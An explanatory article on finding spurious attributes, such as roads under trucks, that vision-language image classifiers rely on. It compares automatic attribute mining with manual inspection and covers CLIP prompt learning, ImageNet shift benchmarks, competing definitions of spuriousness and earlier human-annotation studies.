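# Finding spurious features without human labels: automatic attribute mining compared with manual inspection in domain generalisation

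## How vision-language classifiers use attributes, and how they are tested on shifted images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a list, such as "freight truck" or "mountain bike". It learns from labelled examples and can come to rely on anything that separates the categories in those examples. Trucks in photographs usually stand on roads, so a classifier can score well on ordinary photographs by responding partly to the road. A drawing of a truck on blank paper has no road, so the same classifier loses part of what it relied on. Researchers call a cue spurious when the classifier relies on it even though it accompanies the object without being part of it.

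People can look for spurious cues by inspecting images and deciding which parts belong to the object. A program can also ask a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Black Sheep in the Herd*. They worked with vision-language classifiers, which compare an image with short texts. A road can affect how these models classify a truck both through the pixels in the training photographs and through a word in the text that describes the truck.

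### From an image to a category

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, the standard vision-language model, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two neural networks that turn images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. The networks received 32,768 pairs at a time during training, and the objective rewarded them for giving each image a vector close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch. Closeness means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

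To classify with CLIP, one writes a text for every category and picks the text that lies closest to the image. With $\phi_I$ for the image encoder, $\phi_L$ for the text encoder, $s$ for cosine similarity and $t_c$ for the text of category $c$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to category $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(s(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(t_y))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{c} \exp\left(s(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(t_c))/\tau\right)}$$

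This is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, with a minimum of 0.01.

Suppose a photograph of a truck has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a freight truck", 0.25 with "a photo of a mountain bike" and 0.21 with "a photo of an apple pie". At a temperature of 0.01 the scores are 27, 25 and 21, and the softmax probabilities are 87.9% for the truck, 11.9% for the bike and 0.2% for the pie. If the similarity with the truck text falls to 0.24, the truck's probability drops to 26.5% and the bike's rises to 72.1%, so the classifier wrongly picks the bike. The exact wording of the category text matters so much because a difference of a few hundredths in similarity can change the predicted category.

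Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare category name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One problem with bare names is that they can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate "crane" categories for the machine and the bird.

### Adapting the model with 16 images per category

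Finding good wording by trial and error is slow. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, automated the search with a method called CoOp. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors that need not correspond to real words, and adjusts those vectors until the model classifies a small set of labelled images correctly. Both encoders stay frozen. Training uses at most 16 images per category, which is called few-shot adaptation. For ImageNet, that is 16,000 of the 1.28 million available images.

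CoOp, which keeps CLIP's encoders frozen, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 66.73% to 71.92% with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, which most later work uses. When the CoOp group instead retrained the whole image encoder (here the smaller ResNet-50) on 16 images per category, accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. Most few-shot methods therefore train only a small add-on and leave most of CLIP unchanged.

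Even a small add-on can overfit the categories it was trained on. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the base-to-new test to measure this. The test splits a dataset's categories into two equal halves, trains on 16 images from each "base" category, and measures accuracy separately on the base categories and on the "new" ones, for which the model has only the names. Over 11 datasets, CoOp averaged 82.69% on base categories and 63.22% on new ones. CLIP with hand-written texts and no further training scored 74.22% on the new categories, so CoOp's training had reduced accuracy there. The paper's own method, CoCoOp, adjusts the learned vectors to each image. It recovered much of the loss, reaching 71.69% on new categories, but scored about two points lower than CoOp on base ones.

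Papers usually combine the two figures using their harmonic mean, $2BN/(B+N)$, which a low score on either half pulls down. CoOp's is 71.66%. The halves are not equally hard, since untrained CLIP scores almost five points higher on the new categories than on the base ones. Results also vary enough between runs that *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages six runs instead of the usual three.

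One way to improve a method's performance on new categories is to change the text it uses. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off between base and new categories to the kind of information in the prompt, and finds that information about the category's text helps but information about the image does not. Attribute-based methods had already been changing the text for some time.

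### Adding attributes to the category text

An attribute is a short phrase for something visible, such as "wheels" or "long tail". An attribute-based method gives each category a list of attributes and adds them to the category text, so $t_c$ in the formula above depends on both the list and the category name. The lists together form the attribute pool.

The rationale is that attributes transfer to new categories better than class names do. A model that has never trained on one breed of cat may still have learned to recognise "pointed ears" and "striped fur" from other breeds. In *ArGue* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2023), adding attributes to CoOp and changing nothing else raised average accuracy on new categories from 63.22% to 75.50%, which is good evidence that the idea works. However, the gain may not come entirely from what the attributes mean, because random strings of characters sometimes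 worked nearly as well in earlier work cited by Tian and colleagues (2025).

Two attribute-based methods matter for the comparison of manual and automatic lists. They get their attributes from different places.

**CPL**, introduced in *Concept-Guided Prompt Learning for Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), selects attributes from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary contains 2,000 common descriptions of colours, materials, shapes and the like, taken from existing datasets. For each description, CPL uses CLIP to find the best-matching training image and stores that image's vector with the words. It then finds the ten stored vectors most similar to each input image and puts their words into the prompt. Two trained components adjust the resulting text vector. Accuracy varied with vocabulary size. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it was 63.67% with 1,000 descriptions,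 66.92% with 2,000 and 66.23% with 3,000.

In this design, the words depend on the picture. Tian and colleagues (2025) describe CPL in a common notation that gives each category its own list of attributes. Such a list is needed to describe deleting "road" from the attributes of "freight truck".

ArGue gets its attributes from GPT-3, a language model that is given the category's name but no images. The prompt contains two worked examples, which list the visual features of a giraffe and a laptop, and then the same question about the new category. Three versions of the question, with five answers each, yield 15 attributes per category. ArGue groups these into three clusters by meaning and keeps the attribute in each cluster that best matches the training images according to CLIP. Training on these three attributes improved results by an average of 0.34 points over training on all 15, and took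 less computation.

The 2023 paper also includes a variant, ArGue-N, which adds the text "the background of a {class}" and trains the model to favour no category when given that text. The 2025 paper's figures for "ArGue" are identical to the 2023 figures for ArGue-N on the base-to-new test and on the four shifted versions of ImageNet described below. The 2025 paper's baseline on these tests is therefore already trained against relying on the background, and any benefit from removing spurious attributes is additional.

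### How "trees" gets into the description of a bicycle

Tian and colleagues report that a language model, when asked what a mountain bike looks like, listed "trees" and "road" along with "wheels", "handle" and "basket". Trees and road describe the bike's surroundings. The researchers suspect that language models learn such associations from their training text, because people who write about mountain bikes also write about where they ride them. ArGue's published list for the oxeye daisy has the same flaw. It includes "grows in grassland habitats" and "prefers sunny, dry places" along with the white petals and yellow centre.

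ArGue's filter does little to remove spurious attributes. It keeps the attributes that best match the training images, so it can keep "trees" for mountain bikes if most of the training photographs of them show trees. The filter is good at discarding attributes that cannot be seen, such as "edible" for a fruit, but it doesn't check whether a visible attribute belongs to the object. CPL has a similar weakness because its lookup compares words with the whole image, including the background.

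A single such attribute in the pool can dominate a category's score. ArGue uses a separate text for each attribute and adds up their exponentiated scores to get the category's score. Suppose a photograph of a mountain bike in a forest has similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.29 with the texts containing "wheels", "handle" and "trees". At a temperature of 0.01, "trees" supplies about 98% of the mountain bike category's total. Most of that score would disappear if the same bike were photographed in front of a white wall.

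### Training on one kind of image, testing on others

Domain generalisation means performing well on test data from a different distribution than the training data, without training on any of the test data. A domain is a set of images with something in common, such as photographs or pencil drawings.

In the older form of the problem, the training data come from several domains. A classifier might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, each labelled by domain, and then be tested on sketches. With several domains, a learning method can look for cues that predict the category in all of them and give less weight to those that work in only one.

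Work on few-shot adaptation of CLIP uses a harder setup. The model trains only on ImageNet, with 16 images from each of the 1,000 categories, and is then tested on four other datasets that share ImageNet's category names. With no second training domain to show which cues will fail, that knowledge has to come from outside the training labels, from a person or another model.

The four test sets, the ImageNet variants, depart from ImageNet in different ways:

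- **ImageNetV2** is a second attempt at the original. Recht and colleagues (2019) followed ImageNet's collection procedure again, using different sources of images.
- **ImageNet-Sketch**, by Wang and colleagues (2019), consists of sketches of the same 1,000 categories.
- **ImageNet-A** holds real, unaltered images that Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) selected because existing ImageNet classifiers did badly on them.
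- **ImageNet-R**, from another team led by Hendrycks in the same year, collects renditions of the objects, among them paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

The table gives their sizes from the CoOp paper and the ViT-B/16 accuracies from the CoCoOp paper, both by Zhou and colleagues.

| Test set | Categories | Images | Images per category (average) | CLIP, no training | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
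| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 66.73% | 71.51% | 71.02% |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 60.83% | 64.20% | 64.07% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 50,889 | 51 | 46.15% | 47.99% | 48.75% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 7,500 | 38 | 47.77% | 49.71% | 50.63% |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 | 150 | 73.96% | 75.21% | 76.18% |

Accuracies are best compared within a row, since two of the sets cover only 200 categories. In these rows, few-shot training improves accuracy on all four variants, though on three of them by much less than on ImageNet itself. It can also lower accuracy. In the CoOp paper, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors scored 65.85% on ImageNet, within a point of CLIP without few-shot training, but only 34.77% on the sketches, more than 11 points below CLIP without that training.

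Results from different image encoders are also not comparable. Zhang and colleagues ran CPL on the variants with ResNet-50 and got 31.05% on ImageNet-A, while the 2025 paper by Tian and colleagues, using ViT-B/16, reports 52.10% for CPL on the same images.

The variants also differ in how much they test a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. A sketch usually has no background, so a classifier can't use "road" to recognise a truck. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so its trucks presumably stand on roads about as often as ImageNet's do. A method that removes a model's dependence on roads should therefore improve accuracy more on the sketches than on ImageNetV2, and an average over the four sets will obscure this difference.

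The accuracies in the table pool all categories. To see what happens when one category loses an attribute, Tian and colleagues use per-category accuracy, or recall, which is the share of a category's images that the model classifies correctly. If a test set contains ten freight trucks and the model recognises seven, the per-category accuracy for "freight truck" is 70%. Images of other things that the model mistakes for trucks do not affect this figure. ImageNetV2 has ten images per category on average, so a single photograph changes the figure by ten percentage points, compared with less than one point in ImageNet-R, which has 150.

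## What makes an attribute spurious

Tian and colleagues follow earlier work on image classifiers in defining a spurious attribute as something that is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. Their automatic method also requires that the attribute strongly influence the classifier's decisions. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, says spurious features are usually thought of as features that help on the training data but are unreliable in general. All three descriptions fit the road under a truck, but many other attributes fit only some of them, because the word "spurious" is used for four different properties.

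### Four properties under one word

| Property | For "road" and "freight truck" | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Separateness | The road is not part of the truck | Knowing what a truck is |
| Correlation | Roads are more common in pictures of trucks than in other pictures | Counting roads in labelled images |
| Reliance | The classifier's score for "freight truck" depends on the road | Altering the road and measuring the change in the score |
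| Harm | The classifier makes mistakes when trucks appear without roads, or roads without trucks | Measuring accuracy on images where the correlation has changed |

An attribute can be separate from the object without being correlated with the category. Clouds are not part of a truck, but if they are just as common above boats and bicycles, a cloud is no evidence that the picture shows a truck. An attribute is correlated with trucks only if it appears in a larger share of truck pictures than of other pictures.

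A correlation is a property of the data, and a classifier may or may not use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, placing spurious correlations in the data and shortcuts in the model. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as "dog" and "vehicle", and trained classifiers on the backgrounds alone. These reached about 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds did predict the category. The researchers then trained another classifier on objects cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from random categories. It scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, so it made almost no use of the correlation, which was unchanged in the ordinary pictures.

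Classifiers also differ in how much they rely on backgrounds, even when none has been trained to ignore them. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that adding noise to a background region in pictures of loggerhead turtles lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points for a ResNet-50, 54 for a CLIP model and 31 for a vision transformer trained without CLIP's text. A spurious attribute that strongly affects one classifier may therefore matter much less for another.

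Relying on a spurious attribute does no harm while its correlation with the label holds. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour predicts the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard training methods kept high accuracy on test sets where colour and label were related in the usual direction, but did poorly where the relation was reversed.

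*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction in its definitions. A feature is "correlated" if it often occurs with the object without implying it, "spurious" if the classifier has also learned to associate it with the category, and "harmful" if it can make the classifier predict the category when the object is absent. Bird feeders are at least partly visible in about 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and several classifiers label a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird. This need not lower accuracy on the standard test set, where nearly every picture with such a feeder may also contain a hummingbird. This definition of harm is narrower than the one in the table, since it excludes cases where the classifier misses an object because the feature that usually accompanies it is absent.

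### Chance associations

A chance association is a non-core attribute that appears in the inspected images by coincidence and does not influence the classifier. It has separateness but lacks correlation, reliance and harm. It can look correlated when someone inspects only a few images.

Suppose fences appear in 10% of all photographs, whatever the category. A person who looks at five photographs of trucks has a 41% chance of seeing at least one fence and an 8% chance of seeing two or more. If 40 different background objects are each this common, about three of them will appear at least twice in the five photographs, and the person might think all three typically appear with trucks.

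Tian and colleagues say that manual inspection can produce false positives. They treat a low weight in the classifier's decisions as a sign that an attribute's presence is coincidental. This inference is loose, because the weight is evidence only of how much the classifier relies on the attribute. "Asphalt" may be strongly correlated with trucks and still get a low weight if "road" already supplies the same information. It would then be a non-core attribute that the classifier doesn't use, rather than a spurious attribute for that classifier or a chance association.

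Coincidences in the training images are different because a classifier can learn them. With 16 training images per category, an object found in 10% of all photographs will appear by chance in at least five of the 16 for about 17 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Even much rarer coincidences can affect a network. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers added a pattern to a few training images of one category and found that a single altered image among 60,000 could be enough for the network to respond to the pattern. Few-shot methods train far fewer parameters and may be less prone to this. But if a classifier relies on such a coincidence, the attribute is spurious and no longer a chance association. It is also likely to cause errors, since there is no reason to expect the same coincidence in new images.

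### Fireboats, pies, trucks and habitats

Water is separate from a fireboat but correlated with it, and Tian and colleagues found that "sea" and "lake" weighed heavily in their classifier's predictions of that category. Whether relying on water does harm depends on the other categories, since water helps to distinguish a fireboat from a fire engine but not from a container ship. Nearly every fireboat in photographs will be afloat, so missing water should rarely cause mistakes outside dry docks and drawings.

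The jet of water that a fireboat sprays is harder to classify, because it comes from the boat's own pumps and is arguably as characteristic of a fireboat as the hull. Neuhaus and colleagues nevertheless use it as an example of a harmful spurious feature, because fountains have jets too. If jets appear in more training images of fireboats than of fountains, a classifier may label a fountain as a fireboat. Two people could agree that this label is wrong and still disagree about whether the jet is part of the fireboat.

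Whether an attribute is correlated with a category can depend on the other categories in the dataset, even for the same photograph. In ImageNet, which also includes trucks and birds, a plate under an apple pie is a strong sign of food. In a dataset that contains only dishes, most of them on plates, the same plate does little to identify the pie.

The road under a truck seems the clearest case of a spurious attribute, but the harm from relying on it depends on where the classifier is used. Sketches with no road expose the reliance, but every picture from a camera fixed above a motorway has a road, so the road doesn't help separate trucks from cars there.

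Animal habitats have been tested the most. The Waterbirds dataset places pictures of birds on land and water backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The birds were the same on both backgrounds, so this is good evidence that CLIP relied on the background and that this reliance harmed its accuracy.

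Results from natural photographs are harder to interpret. The CounterAnimals dataset groups photographs of each animal by whether the background is common or rare for it, and CLIP models do worse on the rare backgrounds. However, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to other differences between the photographs, such as the viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also found that isolating the animal from its background hardly changed the accuracy gaps for two large CLIP models, which were about 10 and 6 points. So even when a habitat is correlated with a category and accuracy falls when the habitat changes, the habitat may not be the main cause of the errors.

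The same problem affects a test by Tian and colleagues. They removed from ImageNet's test set the images most similar to the identified spurious attributes. The accuracy of one few-shot method, PromptSRC, was 72.46% on the full set and 63.06% on the remaining images. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the method relies on the missing attributes, and partly because pictures without the usual surroundings are unusual in other ways.

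### A causal definition

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, attributes such correlations to coincidence or to an outside variable that affects both. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) turn the causal idea into a measure for individual features. They work with text, but their definitions can be applied to images.

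Let $a$ be one feature of an example, $r$ everything else in it, and $y$ a label such as "truck". $L_{+a}$ is the true label the example would have if someone added the feature and left the rest alone, and $L_{-a}$ the true label it would have if someone replaced the feature with something else. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature changes the label:

$$\text{PN} = \Pr\left(L_{-a} \neq y \;\middle|\; a \text{ present, rest } r \text{, true label } y\right)$$

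The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label $y$:

$$\text{PS} = \Pr\left(L_{+a} = y \;\middle|\; a \text{ absent, rest } r \text{, true label not } y\right)$$

A feature's spuriousness is one minus its PS averaged over all contexts. Any feature with a value above zero is spurious to some degree.

Erasing the road from a picture of a truck still leaves a picture of a truck, so the road's probability of necessity (PN) is about zero. Adding a road to a picture of a pie does not turn the pie into a truck, so the road's probability of sufficiency (PS) is also about zero. Joshi and colleagues call features of this kind irrelevant and argue that a model should ignore them.

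Other features have a low PS but a high PN. The word "not" often decides whether one sentence contradicts another, although many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives stripes as a visual example. They are important for recognising a zebra, but a pedestrian crossing has them too. Stripes are part of the zebra, so they fail the test of separateness and count as a core attribute, but a classifier that relies on them alone will still make mistakes. Core attributes can therefore cause harm, and a search limited to backgrounds would never find them.

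Joshi and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters by removing features from a language model's internal representation. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Removing an artificial cue, a pair of exclamation marks, barely changed accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed information about how many words the two sentences shared, a necessary but insufficient feature.

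Applied literally to images, the definition would make "wheels" nearly as spurious as "road", because adding wheels to a shed does not make it a truck, and a truck without wheels is usually still a truck. Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature, and suggest accepting features with a high PS in practice. They also note that a person must check the altered examples to calculate PN and PS. Both probabilities concern the true label, not the classifier's output, so they do not measure whether a particular classifier relies on the feature.

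### When context helps

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to the view, held by many researchers, that any correlation between an object and its background is a flaw to remove. In one of their examples, CLIP labels a car as a plug when given a tight crop, but labels it correctly when given the whole scene. In another, the background misleads CLIP, which recognises an apple from the crop but labels the full picture a tennis ball. They also cite an ImageNet experiment in which a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on objects got wrong.

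To estimate how often a classifier needs the background, Xiao and colleagues counted the pictures that it classified correctly until the object was placed on a background from a random category. These made up about 35% of the test images. The figure is probably too high, because a random background can mislead the classifier as well as remove useful information. Still, a classifier that learned to ignore backgrounds by training on random ones was less accurate on the original pictures. The researchers point out that people use context too, and may need it when an object is blurry or distorted.

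The strongest evidence for caution comes from the same study, where for 87.5% of the objects the researchers could find a background that made the classifier choose the background's category. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) cites similar findings for newer systems, which recognise objects less well in unexpected scenes and sometimes report expected objects that are not there.

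Much of the dispute is about whether the correlation will hold where the classifier is used. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every domain, and unstable otherwise. It shows that an unstable feature can still be useful if the classifier relearns how that feature relates to the label in the new domain. The method uses the stable feature to roughly label the new images, then learns the unstable feature's relationship to the label from those rough labels.

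In a ColoredMNIST experiment, the shape of a digit gives the right label 75% of the time, and colour is more informative but reverses its meaning in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy. A standard method that relies only on stable features reached 69.7%, and an adaptive method that relearns what colour indicates reached 88.1%. The adaptive method combines the two cues by adding their log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a label divided by the probability of the alternative), with a correction if one label is more common. If shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for one label and the relearned colour gives 9 to 1 for the other, the combined odds are 3 to 1 for the label that colour indicates, so the method follows colour whenever the two disagree.

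This method's guarantee holds only if the two cues are independent given the label and shape is at least slightly informative in the new domain. The method also needs several training domains to identify stable features, and unlabelled images from the new domain. Few-shot training on ImageNet alone provides neither, so whoever trains the classifier has to decide in advance which attributes to keep. Removing every non-core attribute is cautious, but it can lower accuracy where context would have helped.

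### How two correct lists can differ

Researchers themselves mean different things by the word. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and recorded the grounds on which each called a correlation spurious. Some papers gave more than one:

| Why the correlation is undesirable | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 44% |
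| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| It is harmful, for example to a social group | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

Failure to generalise corresponds roughly to harm in the earlier table, and irrelevance often corresponds to separateness. Bell and Wang show how much irrelevance depends on the task with an ImageNet picture of a tench, a kind of fish, held by the person who caught it. The person is irrelevant when the only correct label is "tench", but someone describing the photograph would almost certainly mention them. A correlation can also be useful when neither variable causes the other. Tides and moonlight both follow the phase of the moon, so the brightness of the night can help to predict the tide without affecting it.

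A person inspecting pictures mainly judges whether an attribute is separate from the object, while SAP, the automatic method of Tian and colleagues, also applies a threshold to the attribute's weight in the classifier's decisions. If the person lists "plate" for "apple pie" and SAP omits it, both lists may be correct, because a plate is not part of a pie and the classifier may make little use of it. Ranking attributes by how strongly they correlate with the category could produce a third list.

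*Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that measures correlations in image captions. A person can optionally review the results, because strong correlations, such as the one between "teeth" and "smile", can be harmless. The correlation between kites and people was weak, with a coefficient of 0.102 where 1 is perfect, but a classifier still recognised kites with 97.9% accuracy in pictures with people and 94.7% in pictures without them.

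Manual inspection and automatic mining can each be wrong about the property they test. A person may mistake part of a truck for background, and a program may overestimate an attribute's weight. Counting the attributes that two lists share does not distinguish these errors from disagreements over what counts as spurious. Distinguishing them requires testing the disputed attributes for the same property.

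## Finding spurious attributes by manual inspection

Most people can easily tell whether a road is part of a truck, but it is much harder to decide which of the many things visible in a million photographs to ask them about. In early studies, people guessed which cues a classifier might use and then labelled images by hand for each guess. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, instead identified the internal features that matter most to a classifier's decisions and asked people only what those features respond to.

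### Salient ImageNet

The network they examined, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. Each neuron produces a number for every image, its activation, and a category's score is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of neuron $j$ in the score for category $i$, and $\bar{r}_j(i)$ the neuron's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to that category. The neuron's importance is

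$$\text{importance}(i,j) = w_{ij}\,\bar{r}_j(i)$$

A neuron's importance to a category is the average amount it adds to the category's score. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each category. They used an adversarially trained network, which learns to give the right answer even when an image has slightly altered pixels meant to mislead it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise, such as water or feathers.

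Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw two panels. The first showed the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps that marked the responsible regions in red, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron even more. The altered images help when the red area covers two things. In pictures of a cougar behind wires, for example, they showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The second panel described the category with a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs.

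The workers said whether the red region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each neuron, which counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

The first round covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, mainly those that two networks classified especially well or badly. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and these belonged to 93 categories. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five neurons spurious. The fourth and fifth most important neurons were spurious more often than the top three, so a thorough search may require inspecting more than five neurons per category.

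The researchers added noise to the same regions to see whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on them. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for any of the core regions, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

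*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended the work to the other 768 categories, where workers judged 468 of 3,840 neurons spurious. The combined dataset lists 630 of the 5,000 judged neurons (12.6%) as spurious, across 357 categories.

Both studies also asked workers whether a neuron's heatmaps marked the same thing across a larger set of the category's images. In the first round, which used 65 images per neuron, a majority said yes for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons. In the extension, which used 260 images per neuron, a majority said yes for 96.5% of core neurons and 86.8% of spurious ones.

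These percentages do not measure how often workers agreed on whether a neuron was core or spurious. A vote of three to two was enough to decide that. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is right 94% of the time, but if only a tenth of the neurons are truly spurious, more than a third of those labelled spurious will actually be core. If each worker is right 90% of the time, that share drops to about 7%.

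### Reducing the number of features to inspect

Inspecting five of a network's 2,048 neurons may reveal little about how it classifies images. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this by restricting networks to the ten neurons with the largest weights for each category. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same type of network that Singla and Feizi used, fell from 61.2% to 29.0% on ImageNet. Ranking neurons by both weight and activation may work better than ranking by weight alone, but predictions could still depend heavily on neurons that nobody inspects.

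Wong and colleagues retrained the last layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving a "sparse" layer that uses only about 20 to 30 neurons per category. For an ordinary ResNet-50, this lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%, and accuracy was still 69.8% with only the top ten neurons. A person can therefore see most of what determines such a network's answer by inspecting a few neurons.

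The team tested this by showing annotators visualisations of five neurons that an adversarially trained network used for an unnamed category. The annotators then guessed which of three images the network would score highest for that category. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

To look for spurious cues, the researchers chose 1,000 pairs of categories from each of two networks, one sparse and one ordinary. Both categories in a pair relied on the same neuron. Five annotators per pair saw the three images from each category that most activated the neuron, without heatmaps. Using two categories helps because images from a single category share many features, most of them unrelated to the neuron. The annotators said whether the six images shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and decided for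 each category whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings.

Annotators found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer, and judged a smaller fraction of the patterns spurious. The researchers then edited some photographs to test the cues the annotators had found. Adding a chain-link fence could change the network's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water could change it to "snorkel".

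Neuhaus and colleagues reduced the work in another way. They described each training image by the amount that every neuron adds to its category's score, and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons that vary most between images of the same category. The score $f_k$ of category $k$ then splits into a constant and one contribution $\alpha_l$ from each combination, or component:

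$$f_k(x) = \text{constant}_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

Inspecting the leading components can reveal cues that are missed by averaging. A bird feeder is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, so a neuron that responds only to feeders adds little to the score on average and can rank below the top five. However, its contribution varies a lot between images, so it can contribute to a leading component.

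For each component, a program altered a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. If the result shows a bird feeder and no bird, and the network still confidently answers "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that answer. One machine-learning researcher looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 categories, each with its generated image, five training images and heatmaps. To count as spurious, a component had to meet three conditions:

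- The generated image mainly showed something other than the object.
- The five training images consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps were mostly off the object.

The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 categories. The two agreed well on the marked components, but the second person checked only those, so their agreement gives no information about missed ones. The first pass took about 45 seconds per category, or 4.5 seconds per component, so the researcher may well have missed some.

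The two lists differ a great deal. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their categories for closer study, and Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of them, including mountain bike (forest), freight car (graffiti) and koala (eucalyptus leaves). Salient ImageNet's questionnaire used graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object, so the workers would probably have marked graffiti as spurious if they had seen a neuron that responded to it. Salient ImageNet has spurious features for 357 categories, and Neuhaus and colleagues have them for 233. Given the 46 categories missing from Salient ImageNet, at least 170 of its categories must be missing from the list by Neuhaus and colleagues, partly because their list includes only features that seem able to trigger the category without the object.

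They tested this with a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. For each of the 100 categories, it has 75 real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds. The test measures how often a classifier gives a higher category score to a photograph of the object than to one of these photographs, with 1 as a perfect result. The adversarially trained network averaged 0.630, an ordinary ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet averaged 0.803, and a large CLIP model adapted to ImageNet averaged 0.912. The test is deliberately hard, since it includes only photographs that had already fooled at least two of four classifiers. Still, the results show that the cues people found by inspecting one network also mislead many others.

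### Judging words instead of neurons

Tian and colleagues describe their manual inspection as a simplified version of Singla and Feizi's. It starts from the words in an attribute pool. For each category, they viewed five random images from the few-shot training set with heatmaps. The researchers themselves then decided whether each of the category's attributes was part of the main object or belonged to something else in the picture.

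In a manual inspection across four datasets, 5.7% of CPL's attributes and 6.1% of ArGue's were marked as spurious, and deleting these improved accuracy on new categories. Two of the datasets are poorly suited to this kind of judgement, because SUN397 consists of scenes and DTD of textures. A judge has to decide whether a boat is part of a harbour, or what the "main object" is in a close-up of striped cloth.

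The simplified version can find only cues that appear in a language model's output or a fixed vocabulary. The random images also provide less information than Salient ImageNet's. If a feeder is fully visible in 15% of hummingbird pictures, there is a 44% chance that none of five random ones will show it. This may not matter for an obvious attribute, since people know without a photograph that a feeder is not part of a bird, but then the judgement depends mostly on the word and the pictures add little.

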